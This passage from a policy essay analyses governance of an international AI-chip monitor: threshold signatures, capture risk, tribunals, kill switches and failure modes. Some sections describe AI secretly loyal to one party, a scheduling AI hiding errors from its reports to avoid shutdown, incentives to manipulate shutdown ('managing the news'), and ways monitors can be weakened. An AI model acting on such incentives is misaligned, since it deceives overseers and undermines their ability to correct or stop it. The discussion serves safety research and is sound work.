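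The Act has had little trouble in Congress. A House of Representatives committee voted 42–0 for it in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July, senators moved to add it and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include all three bills in the final defence package, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

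As Eastland describes it, the Act directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, but it would not allow anyone to disable the chips. Its supporters point out that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips were, and that on-site audits would be an acceptable alternative to electronic tracking.

But the Act's requirements could easily expand. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate bill, says that the Commerce Department would have a year to assess further measures, including "workload verification" (checking what a chip is computing). The department could then make them compulsory within two years. Foster also plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. Withholding a licence from a chip abroad would come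 close to the remote shutdown that worried the Chinese regulator in 2025.

Chinese objections have been more about control than technology. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) warned that location checks could bring even European and Asian research institutes within reach of American regulators. According to VOA, the November 2026 US rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad applies to data centres that let them use more than the equivalent of about 330 advanced chips. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, a foreign ministry spokesman calls this "long-arm jurisdiction". Unlike the Act, which concerns a chip's location, the rule concerns who uses it.

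The American government also has informal influence over Nvidia. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied it directly. A foreign customer deciding whether to trust Nvidia's cloud service has to consider who could put pressure on the company.

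None of these measures would let China or Malaysia check a data centre in Texas. The United States writes the rules, an American company collects the data, and American officials conduct the audits. For other countries to accept a monitor voluntarily, it would have to cover American sites too and send its reports to several governments.

### Loyalties planted in the software

A monitor that several governments run together could still secretly work for one of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) discusses this danger for AI in general. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. AI that can do their work removes that obstacle. Its developers might make it openly loyal to a leader, or secretly loyal, so that it appears to serve everyone while advancing the interests of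 whoever had it trained. A secretly loyal AI could also pass its loyalty on to later systems it helped build.

A secret loyalty in a narrow classifier can only be a bias, such as a low score for every site that one country runs. The classifier cannot detect a coup under way and change its behaviour to help. A general model with a secret loyalty could delay an alarm or word a summary so that the inspector loses interest, even in situations that the person who planted the loyalty never imagined.

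The parties can test the classifier for crude biases by giving it the same measurements under different hosts' names and comparing the scores. Better still, they can remove the host's name from the data. A careful saboteur would tie the bias to something less obvious than a name, so the parties also need to control the training, as they would to guard against a hidden backdoor.

Engineers could also unknowingly pass a bias from one classifier to the next by using the current one to label training examples for its replacement. Language models can pass on traits even through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. The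 effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built from different base models. So engineers should not train a new version of the monitor on the output of the old one. If the operator uses language models to summarise documents, it should use models from more than one developer and compare their summaries. Davidson and colleagues similarly want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers.

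### Requiring several signatures

Threshold approval would protect the monitor from takeover by any single party. Adding a sensor, releasing new software or opening a host's raw data would need approval from at least *k* of the *n* parties.

Cryptography can enforce this rule by splitting the key that signs changes to the monitor. Adi Shamir published the classic method in 1979. For a three-of-five rule, the key is the height at which a secret parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives one other point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three parties can reconstruct it and find the key. Two parties learn nothing about the key, because for every possible height, some parabola crosses the axis there and passes through their two points. In newer schemes, the parties can sign together without assembling the key.

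If each party is captured independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them are is:

P(capture) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from *i* = *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* parties out of *n*. Blocking an action takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, so the same formula gives the chance that a justified request fails. The table assumes that each party has a 10% chance of being captured and, separately, a 10% chance of refusing a justified request.

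| Rule | Chance that captured parties can approve an action | Refusals that block an action | Chance that a justified request fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2 | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 3 | 2.6% |

Requiring four of five parties to approve, instead of three, makes capture almost 20 times less likely, but justified requests then fail about ten times as often. The stricter rule suits anything that widens the monitor's powers, since waiting a few months for a new kind of sensor usually does little harm. Repairing a serious software flaw is more urgent, so three of five might be enough. Adding parties improves both numbers, as the five-of-seven rule shows, although consulting seven governments takes longer.

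MIRI's proposed Executive Council would at first have only two members. If both had to agree, the chance of capture would be 1%, and a justified request would fail 19% of the time.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, already uses a threshold rule. It keeps the system's master signing key at two guarded sites. Each site has seven volunteers from around the world, and at least three must take part to use the key. A shared key can be unusable even when nobody refuses to take part. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a signing ceremony because a safe would not open. Both sites are in the United States, so a single government could seize them even though the volunteers share control of the key. A global monitor should keep its signing equipment in the territories of several parties, so that no government can seize enough pieces to use the key.

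### When the parties are not independent

All these numbers assume that capturing one party makes it no easier to capture another, which is probably the least realistic part of the calculation. If all five parties bought their signing devices from one manufacturer, an intelligence service that controlled the manufacturer would control every signature. If two parties always voted with a more powerful close ally, capturing that ally would give control of three votes.

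| Situation, with a 10% chance of capturing each independent party | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All parties are independent | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| 2% chance that somebody controls the maker of all the signing devices | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Three parties always follow one of them | 10% | 1.9% |

A shared supplier makes capture under the four-of-five rule more than 40 times as likely and removes most of its advantage over a three-of-five rule. Adding more parties would not help if they bought the same device. An alliance can be worse than the table suggests because allies who already agree don't have to be captured, so under a three-of-five rule, three allies would control the monitor.

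Avoiding shared suppliers is fairly cheap, since a signing device is a small security module and each party could make or buy its own. Baker and colleagues' case for common designs would still apply to the sensors. The parties should also avoid relying on the same AI model for advice, because a loyalty planted in that model could influence all their votes at once. Alliances are a harder problem. The parties could require at least one approving vote from each rival bloc, but they would have to agree on what the blocs were and redraw them as alliances changed.

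### Rotating staff, courts and rivals

A 10% risk also needs a time period. Suppose each party's delegation has a 10% chance per year of being captured without anyone noticing. After five years, each delegation has a 41% chance of being under someone else's control, and the chance that at least three of the five are is about 33%. If every party replaced its whole delegation each year, the chance of a captured majority would stay at 0.9% in any one year, or about 4% over five years.

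Rotation can remove a bribed official, but it won't help if her government is the problem, because the same government will send her replacement. Rotation also makes inspectors less effective, because they get better at noticing oddities as they come to know a site. The operator could move inspectors between hosts every year or two and keep them in the service for longer. It should employ them directly, as the United Nations did after the espionage in Iraq.

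Courts can limit lawful function creep, but only if they hear from someone who opposes the operator. Between 1979 and 2012, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. Its defenders say that judges had many applications changed before ruling on them, but the judges normally heard only from the government. The appeals court that ruled against the phone-records programme also heard from the American Civil Liberties Union, which could challenge the programme only because Snowden had revealed it.

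An international tribunal for the monitor would therefore need an advocate with access to secret records whose job is to argue against the operator. Hosts should also be able to bring cases. The parties could make the tribunal's approval technically necessary by giving it a separate key. If the tribunal also had a 10% chance of capture, requiring its signature as well as four of the other five would reduce the overall risk of capture from 0.05% to 0.005%. But if it were equally likely to refuse a justified request, 17% of justified requests would fail, so its approval should be required only for new powers and access to raw data.

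Rival states are probably the best safeguard against one state taking over the monitor. The United States and China each have the expertise to find the other's backdoors and a strong reason to publicise them. But where their interests align, rivals might quietly ignore each other's minor violations, or agree to use the monitor against a third country whose AI industry is catching up. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons while the others accept inspections of all their nuclear material. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, and built its own bomb. A council that included some countries with few chips would be less likely to agree to such a bargain, as long as the large powers could not outvote them on everything.

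### Seeing without being able to act

Even if every party receives every report, some may be less able than others to act on them. From 2009, a panel of experts monitored compliance with United Nations sanctions on North Korea. In March 2024, when the panel was investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons, Russia used its Security Council veto to end the panel's mandate. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team. The team can still see and publish violations, but it has no authority from the United Nations, and Russia can ignore it.

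A monitor of AI development would have the same problem. A threshold rule could give Brazil a full share in approving changes and reading alarms, but if an alarm concerned a laboratory in California or Shanghai, Brazil could do little except complain. An obedient monitor would not solve this, because it would still be reporting violations to governments that could not stop them. Plan A proposes sharing the power to enforce by making American chips depend on Chinese messages, but only the two strongest countries would have that power.

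Some smaller countries have leverage of their own. ASML and Tokyo Electron make equipment that chip factories need, so the Dutch and Japanese governments could block sales to a country that broke the agreement. This would spread enforcement more widely than votes on a council could, but it works only if those governments make their own decisions. According to Eastland, the Match Act, one of the other two chip bills in the American defence package, would have US officials negotiate with allies over sales of such equipment to China and then impose American controls beyond US borders.

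## Who should be able to correct it or switch it off?

Spreading control of a monitor among several parties makes it hard to seize, but also hard to stop. If any one of five parties could switch it off, a host planning a prohibited training run would need to win over only one of them for the length of the run. If nobody could switch it off, a classifier that had learned to flag one country's cooling systems would keep flagging them even after engineers discovered the mistake.

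The conflict is easier to manage if the parties treat the monitor's recording and enforcement separately. Stopping enforcement while the sensors keep recording gives a wrongly accused host relief and preserves the evidence, but switching off the sensors leaves a gap in the record that may be impossible to fill. So it should be fairly easy to suspend a penalty and very hard to stop the recording. Suspending enforcement could still help a violator, since a large cluster can finish a prohibited run in little more than a day. The suspect run should therefore stay paused during the dispute, and only sanctions and other lasting measures should wait until it is settled.

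### Software that makes plans

The software itself is harder to correct if it plans ahead. Suppose the operator uses a system that schedules inspections a year in advance and earns a point for every violation the inspectors find. It would earn 100 points if it ran all year and none if someone shut it down in January, which it estimates has a 10% chance of happening. Its expected score is therefore 90 points. It could raise that score by up to 10 points by reducing the risk of shutdown, for example by leaving an embarrassing mistake out of its reports, so it has a reason to do this even if it has no fear of death.

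Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an AI that would at least tolerate correction, would not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and would repair its safety mechanisms or report that they had broken. It would also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it modified itself or built other systems. They then studied a simpler case with a single shutdown button. They looked for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes for the AI to maximise, that would meet five conditions:

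1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make people press it.
4. Any systems it builds, and any later versions of itself, also obey the button.
5. Until someone presses the button, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third conditions conflict. If shutdown scores lower than working, the AI will have an incentive to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it scores higher, the AI will have an incentive to get them to press it.

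Armstrong's proposal, called utility indifference, tries to balance the two exactly. If someone presses the button, the AI receives a score for shutting down plus a compensation term for the points it has lost. Let *N* be the points it expects if nobody presses the button, *S* the points it expects for shutting down if somebody does, and *p* the probability that somebody does. The compensation is *N* − *S*, so the AI expects:

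*p* × (*S* + *N* − *S*) + (1 − *p*) × *N* = *N*

The probability *p* cancels out, so the inspection scheduler's expected score is 100 points however likely people are to shut it down. It therefore gains nothing by hiding its mistakes.

But an indifferent AI also has no reason to help. If the scheduler loses 0.01 points a year by maintaining the button's wiring, it will let the wiring fail. It won't bother to make the systems it builds obey the button either, so the proposal does not meet the fourth condition.

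The compensation can reward the AI for getting itself shut down. Suppose next year is equally likely to be a good year, worth 100 points, or a bad one, worth none. The scheduler expects 50. If it can arrange for people to press the button only in bad years, then *N*, the average over the years when nobody presses it, rises to 100. The scheduler gains 50 points without finding any more violations. Soares and his co-authors call this "managing the news". Designers can prevent it by basing the compensation on what would have happened if something had blocked the button. But the AI will then plan as though nobody will ever press the button, so it will not prepare for a handover to human inspectors. Soares and his co-authors concluded that none of their proposals clearly met all the conditions.

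In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains why the problem is so hard to solve. He proves that agents whose preferences satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often give up something of value to prevent or cause a press of the button, and that more patient agents will give up more. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose the scheduler could use some of its inspectors' time to block a shutdown. It would then find 49 violations instead of 50 if it ran for six months, and 99 instead of 100 if it ran for a year. Because blocking is worse at both lengths, the scheduler doesn't do it, even though blocking would make the longer run more likely.

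Thornley and colleagues tested a training method for this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). Their agents moved around small simulated grids, and learned to pursue their goals well at each run length and to choose between run lengths more or less at random. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a system that could plan inspections across the world. The argument also requires that an agent give something up to resist shutdown, and Thornley thinks it always will.

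For a monitor, the main drawback is that such an agent would be equally unwilling to use any resources to stop an intruder or a host from cutting its power. Seals and inspectors, instead of the software's goals, would have to protect it against sabotage. Thornley's work also concerns shutdown, while the parties to an agreement would more often want the scheduler to accept a new rule and keep running.

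### Software that only sorts

A classifier does not plan, so it cannot act to prevent its own correction. The question is who may change its thresholds, training data and list of violations. Anyone who controls these can effectively switch the monitor off, even if it has no off switch.

Suppose the classifier raises an alarm for any job that scores above 0.9. If someone raises the threshold to 0.99, the share of prohibited jobs it detects falls from 99% to 50%. In a year with ten prohibited jobs, about five would get through. The change could easily look like an improvement, because the sensors would still work, staff would still write reports, and false alarms would become rarer. An official could do similar damage by exempting a site, narrowing the definition of a training run, or retraining the classifier on examples that label a friendly country's jobs as permitted.

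The parties therefore need different rules for different changes. The table extends the threshold approvals that protect a monitor from capture.

| Change | Who might want it for bad reasons | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a penalty against one site | A government protecting a friend | Any one party, for a few days, while the suspect job stays paused |
| Repairing a software flaw | Whoever wrote the repair | Three of five parties |
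| Raising the alarm threshold or exempting a site | A host with something to hide | Four of five, after a published test |
| Lowering the alarm threshold, or adding a violation or a sensor | An operator or state seeking more power | Four of five and the tribunal |
| Switching off the sensors | A host about to break the agreement | Four of five, with the monitored chips idle until the sensors return |

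For the published test, the operator could run the old and new versions of the monitor on last year's records and list every job on which they disagreed. The other parties could then check every alarm that the new version dropped. The requirement for idle chips is adapted from MIRI's draft agreement and ensures that nobody gains computing time by disabling the monitor.

### Should it ever refuse an order?

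These approval rules depend on the monitor obeying the people it is supposed to obey. If it always obeys, it will serve whoever captures it, including a president who has cancelled elections. A monitor that refuses orders it considers illegitimate might stop him, but it might also refuse the engineers who come to repair it.

Plan A eventually accepts the second risk. As Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten, the AIs would take charge of matters such as nuclear weapons once people were very certain that the AIs were aligned, perhaps around 2040. Elected and unelected leaders would keep control of ordinary policy, but if one of them attempted a coup and ordered a launch, the AI would refuse. This would follow years of alignment research by AIs as capable as the most gifted humans, whereas a monitor has to work before that research is done.

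Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 orders a year, one of them from somebody who has captured it, and misjudges the legitimacy of 1% of orders. It will probably refuse the bad order, along with about ten good ones. That might be acceptable if the mistakes were spread evenly, but a monitor with a mistaken idea of its purpose would tend to see attempts to fix that idea as illegitimate, so it would refuse the corrections it needed most.

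The monitor is safer if it checks who signed an order than if it judges the motives behind it. The parties then have to decide whose signature counts. If the monitor obeys a named person, decisions are quick and responsibility for them is clear, but that person can take bribes, give in to threats or die. If it obeys whoever holds an office, control passes to each successor, but a general who seized the presidency would immediately control the monitor too.

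A written rule can't be bribed, but somebody has to interpret it, and the American government's reading of "relevant" in section 215 shows how broad an interpretation can be. A rule also doesn't update itself when it becomes outdated. If better algorithms made a run of 10²³ FLOP dangerous, a monitor that followed only MIRI's original thresholds would still treat it as a job that needed approval, not as a prohibited one. Several parties acting jointly could update the rule and would be harder to capture, but they could also deadlock or agree to harm a country outside the group.

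A combination of the last two seems best. The monitor would follow the written rule from day to day, and several parties together could amend the rule. Some orders should be impossible to carry out even if every party signs them. For example, if the sensors only count chips, the monitor cannot hand over employees' messages, so its software never has to decide whether to refuse. Human staff can make the harder judgements, as long as they can take an order they think unlawful to the tribunal without losing their jobs.

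### Stop by default, or run by default?

An off switch for the chips needs a default for when nobody gives an instruction. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed that industrial-scale AI chips should stop unless each of three international bodies signs an authorization every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the signers could not exempt an ally or single out an enemy. He suggested adopting this if legal liability for AI developers proved too weak.

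The opposite default is to let chips run until somebody halts them. Plan A mostly works this way, since data centres would operate normally unless the rival power decided to destroy them. It also relies partly on renewal, because the chips would need "continue" messages from the rival.

| Event | Chips stop unless three bodies sign | Chips run until a party halts them |
|---|---|---|
| A signer goes offline | Every chip stops when the last permission runs out | Permitted work continues, but so might a prohibited run that the missing party would have halted |
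| Somebody bribes one signer | That signer can stop every chip, but cannot keep any running alone | That party can halt its rival's chips or ignore a violation |
| The parties go to war | Signing probably ends and all chips stop, unless a host has disabled the lock | Each side has a reason to halt the other's chips first |

Accidental stoppages are the main weakness of the renewal system. If each of the three bodies independently had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, there would be a 79% chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year. Accepting any two of the three signatures would reduce this to about 1.5%. The bodies could also sign a month in advance, but they would then need a month to stop anything. Even weekly signatures would be too slow for some prohibited runs. They would interrupt a run on 1,000 H100s, but a run on 10,000 could finish between signatures.

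It must be possible in practice to stop a system that runs by default, but in the United States it may not be. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI quickly. If its owners refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court. Cutting grid power might not work anyway, since on-site backup generators kept data centres running in two recent cases when the grid connection failed. The paper adds that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

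AI companies are building their own kill switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested that governments might eventually require a kill switch that a third party can verify, as reported by Rai in *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*. The simplest way to verify one is to use it. Each month, the operator could withhold permission from a random 0.1% of chips for an hour and check that they stopped. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures prevent favouritism by making it impossible for the signers to stop only some chips, but this would also rule out the test.

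The right default depends on what a chip is used for. A large training site can survive an interruption of several days, so its chips could reasonably stop if they don't receive a renewal. Chips that help run hospitals or power grids should keep running until somebody halts them. The parties would have to keep the two kinds of chip on separate sites, since nobody can yet reliably tell from a chip alone what it is doing.

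### The mutual halt power and its critics

Plan A gives each superpower the ability to wreck much of the other's economy, and the blogger 1a3orn doubts that either would sign up for that. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), 1a3orn objects that the plan describes in detail how the two countries could destroy each other's computing power but gives no procedure for settling a dispute before they do. (A separate objection, to the surveillance that the plan makes possible, concerns the concentration of power.)

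In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI acquire new abilities after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and suspects that the lack of a procedure for settling such disputes is no accident. With only two main parties, any tie-breaking rule that one liked would probably be unacceptable to the other.

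The trigger for a shutdown is also ambiguous. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch, but the sign that AI was about to run out of control might be a consensus among experts who often disagree. Leaders would therefore expect the power to halt chips to be less useful for preventing loss of control and more likely to be used for other purposes. China might halt everyone's chips because its economy depended on them less, or an unstable American president might halt them in anger.

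Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He thought research transparency and the mutual halt power would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle disputes as they arose. 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing, because leaders would be trading a diffuse, uncertain risk from AI for a definite one from their greatest rival.

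Kokotajlo is right that the plan should be judged against the alternatives, not against perfection, but his reply does not show that anybody would sign it. The parties could partly address this by agreeing that a new technique stays prohibited until both sides allow it. In the 2031 dispute, the American objection would be enough to keep the technique prohibited, without a tie-breaker or a threat. Each side could then block the other's innovations for commercial reasons, so an objection should lapse after a year unless the objecting government renews it with published evidence.

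The trigger could also be partly fixed by limiting the halt power to violations that inspectors can observe, such as unregistered chips or a refused inspection, and sending disagreements about new techniques through the slower procedure. Nuclear warning was never as clear as 1a3orn suggests. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false.

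Using the power for unrelated purposes is much harder to prevent, because both countries might see an advantage in it. Forethought calculates from Plan A's figures that China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States in 2040. If both sides destroyed the chips exposed to the deal, leaving only those in storage, China would have only a tenth as much as the United States. That might appeal to an American government, and also to a Chinese one if China's factories needed fewer AI chips than American offices did. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that valuable data centres left deliberately vulnerable could invite seizure or sabotage, or be destroyed in a false alarm.

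Forethought worries about almost the opposite, that nobody would use the power when it was needed. In nuclear deterrence, neither side fires because the other would fire back. If the same logic applied here, China would not destroy American data centres after an American violation, because it would then lose its own. It might join the race instead. A halt would also do more economic damage as more of both economies came to depend on the exposed data centres, factories and robots.

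In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo treats the growing losses from a breakdown as an advantage, since each year of cooperation gives both countries more to lose. Both arguments can be correct, because larger losses discourage a government from cheating if it expects punishment but also make the punishment less believable.

Forethought suggests that the two countries might eventually program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, with no human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but it would leave no one in Petrov's position to question a false alarm. In the earlier example of a million jobs a year, even two independent checks produced about one false alarm a year, and here each one could lead to an air strike on the data centres of a nuclear power.

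Smaller steps would be more believable and easier to reverse. A government could withhold "continue" messages from 1% of its rival's chips for a day, then from 10% for a week, and reserve destruction for a violation that continued. This gradual response might work in the early years of Plan A but would be far too slow by the end. Plan A would let computing power grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040 while holding back software. Forethought estimates that if the deal collapsed, a runaway cycle of AI systems improving AI would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, compared with perhaps a year at the start. This is a reason to limit the growth in chips as well as capabilities.

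### Expiry dates

Expiry dates on the monitor's powers protect hosts, but if the whole agreement expired, everyone would lose protection at once, perhaps after chips had accumulated for years. Powers to collect new kinds of data should therefore lapse unless the parties renew them, while the basic duty to register chips should continue unless a large majority votes to end it.

Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted a few decades. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Alexander infers that an AI agreement should aim to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Frequent renewals would make it difficult for an agreement to last even that long. If each renewal had a 5% chance of failing, an agreement would have an 86% chance of reaching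 its twentieth year with five-year terms, but a 38% chance with yearly terms.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant that complained of a serious violation could notify the United Nations Security Council if talks failed. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. A monitor's enforcement measures could also take effect by default so that no single government could veto them, but a government could still refuse to cooperate.

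The parties will also need to change the rules between renewals. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that nobody in 2037 should stick to a plan written in 2026, and that the length of a pause should depend on how alignment research is going and whether the deal looks stable. Review dates let the parties make changes without putting the whole agreement at risk each time.

### Appeals

A host should be able to challenge an alarm, the length of a pause or the rule itself. The Iran deal allowed about 35 days for talks before a complaint could go to the Security Council, but a large cluster can complete a prohibited run in little more than a day, so the job has to stay paused during the appeal. That could ruin a small company. If 10,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 35 days would cost about $17 million. The parties could pay this from a common fund whenever a host won its appeal.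 With two independent checks and about one wrongful pause a year, that would be a small expense for the governments involved.

Hosts could also use appeals to learn how the monitor works. A company that lost its case might discover which measurement had revealed its violation and find a way to disguise that signal next time. The tribunal's independent advocate could examine the sensitive evidence on the host's behalf, while the host was told the alleged violation and given the readings supporting it. Some information would still leak, so the operator should assume that a method it has used in a case will become less effective.

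An appeals body also has to keep working when the governments it rules against try to block it. 1a3orn offers the World Trade Organization's dispute system as an example of a procedure meant to replace a contest of power. In December 2019, its Appellate Body no longer had enough members to hear new cases, because the United States had blocked appointments for more than two years. A government that lost a case could then keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one could hear. The monitor's tribunal could avoid this if its members stayed in office until their successors took over. Each case would also need a deadline, after which the side responsible for the delay would lose.

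## Would it be a single point of failure?

A tribunal can correct a monitor's mistakes only while the monitor is working and its rightful operator controls it. A single point of failure is a component whose loss alone brings down everything that depends on it. A worldwide monitor could become one if it stopped detecting violations and nobody noticed, or if it wrongly halted permitted computing everywhere. An intruder could also take over its access to every site it covers.

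Reducing one of these risks can increase another. If chips stopped by default, any breakdown of the monitor would be obvious but would halt them worldwide. Hosts would have little reason to report a breakdown if their chips kept running by default.

### Failing quietly

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working. The operators relied on it and took more than an hour to realise it had failed. Several major power lines went down in that time, and by late afternoon about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

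The same mistake would be easy to make with an AI monitor, because a working monitor and a broken one both report very little when hosts are complying. The regular "all OK" signals from chips would show that the sensors were on, but not that a new version of the classifier had stopped recognising violations. Auditors could detect that failure with the same harmless planted violations that would expose suppressed alarms.

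Suppose a bad update cuts the monitor's detection rate for prohibited jobs from 99% to 50%, and auditors plant five violations. The damaged monitor would miss at least two of them 81% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a healthy one, so two misses in five would be strong evidence of a fault. At one test a day, the auditors would need most of a week to notice, and a large cluster could finish a prohibited run well before then. They would need about five tests a day to notice within about a day.

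A quiet failure also does more harm if people have stopped preparing for one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, some invention will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and at cooperation between states. He discussed worldwide, real-time surveillance as one possible response. One objection is that surveillance would create a false sense of security. If it appeared to work, spending on other defences would seem wasteful, and the world would have nothing to fall back on when it failed.

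Whether this objection succeeds depends on how much people overestimate the monitor. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening over some period, and would cause 100 units of harm in an unprepared world or 50 in a prepared one.

- With preparation and no monitor, the expected harm is 10 units.
- With a monitor that cuts the risk to 2%, it is 2 units, even if everybody stops preparing.
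- With a monitor that secretly does nothing, and no preparation, it is 20 units.

On these numbers, a monitor is worth having if it removes more than half the risk, but if it removes less and everybody still trusts it, it is worse than having no monitor.

### Halting everything

The most instructive accident of the second kind came from a monitoring system. The American security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that watches computers for signs of attack. To do this, Falcon has wide access to each machine and runs in the core of the Windows operating system, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

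On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small configuration file meant to gather information about new kinds of attack. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Less than 1% of all Windows machines crashed, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Hospitals cancelled appointments, television stations went off the air and airlines' schedules were severely disrupted. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, according to its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

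CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not release the smaller files in stages because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. It had tested this type of file in March, and four earlier ones had worked, but a bug in the checking software let a faulty one through. After the accident, CrowdStrike promised to release these files in stages too and to give customers more control over them.

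The operator of an AI monitor would also be tempted to treat some changes as too minor for full testing, such as a revised threshold or a new entry in a list of chip types. Releasing every change in stages would cost much less than a worldwide mistake. If a bad update stopped 4 million H100s that each rent for $2 an hour, the idle chips would cost $8 million an hour, or about $1.9 billion over ten days. If the update had first gone to only 4,000 chips, the same fault would cost about $1.9 million. The first group should include the same proportion of each country's chips, so that no country bears more than its share of the accidents.

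Some of the precautions against cheating would make recovery slower. CrowdStrike went back to the previous file after 78 minutes. A monitor's devices might reject older versions, and several parties would have to sign any replacement, which could easily take longer than that. The parties could avoid this delay by signing two packages for each update, the new version and a copy of the old one with a higher version number. The operator would release the copy only if the new version failed.

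A faulty update might also stop only one country's chips. CrowdStrike's file did not affect Mac or Linux machines, and American and Chinese chips would probably run different software. Losing one country's chips would do less economic damage than losing both, but to that country it could look like the start of an attack. Both governments should therefore know in advance when each update will go out, and the operator should never send one during a dispute between them unless both agree.

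### Somebody else's access

Many governments require telephone companies to build systems that let police listen to calls with legal permission. These systems are the closest existing equivalent to the access a monitor would have, and outsiders have used them.

According to The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps*, intruders in Greece used an interception feature to tap the phones of 106 Vodafone customers, including the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis, from just before the Athens Olympics in August 2004 until March 2005. A Greek privacy watchdog fined the company €76 million, which Vodafone said it would challenge in court. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), which says the tapping lasted ten months, reports that Vodafone Greece had never bought the feature. It came with an upgrade to a telephone switch in 2003. Because the company hadn't ordered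 it, it also lacked the tools to audit its use, and it discovered the tapping only when some text messages went astray. In 2015 nobody knew who was responsible.

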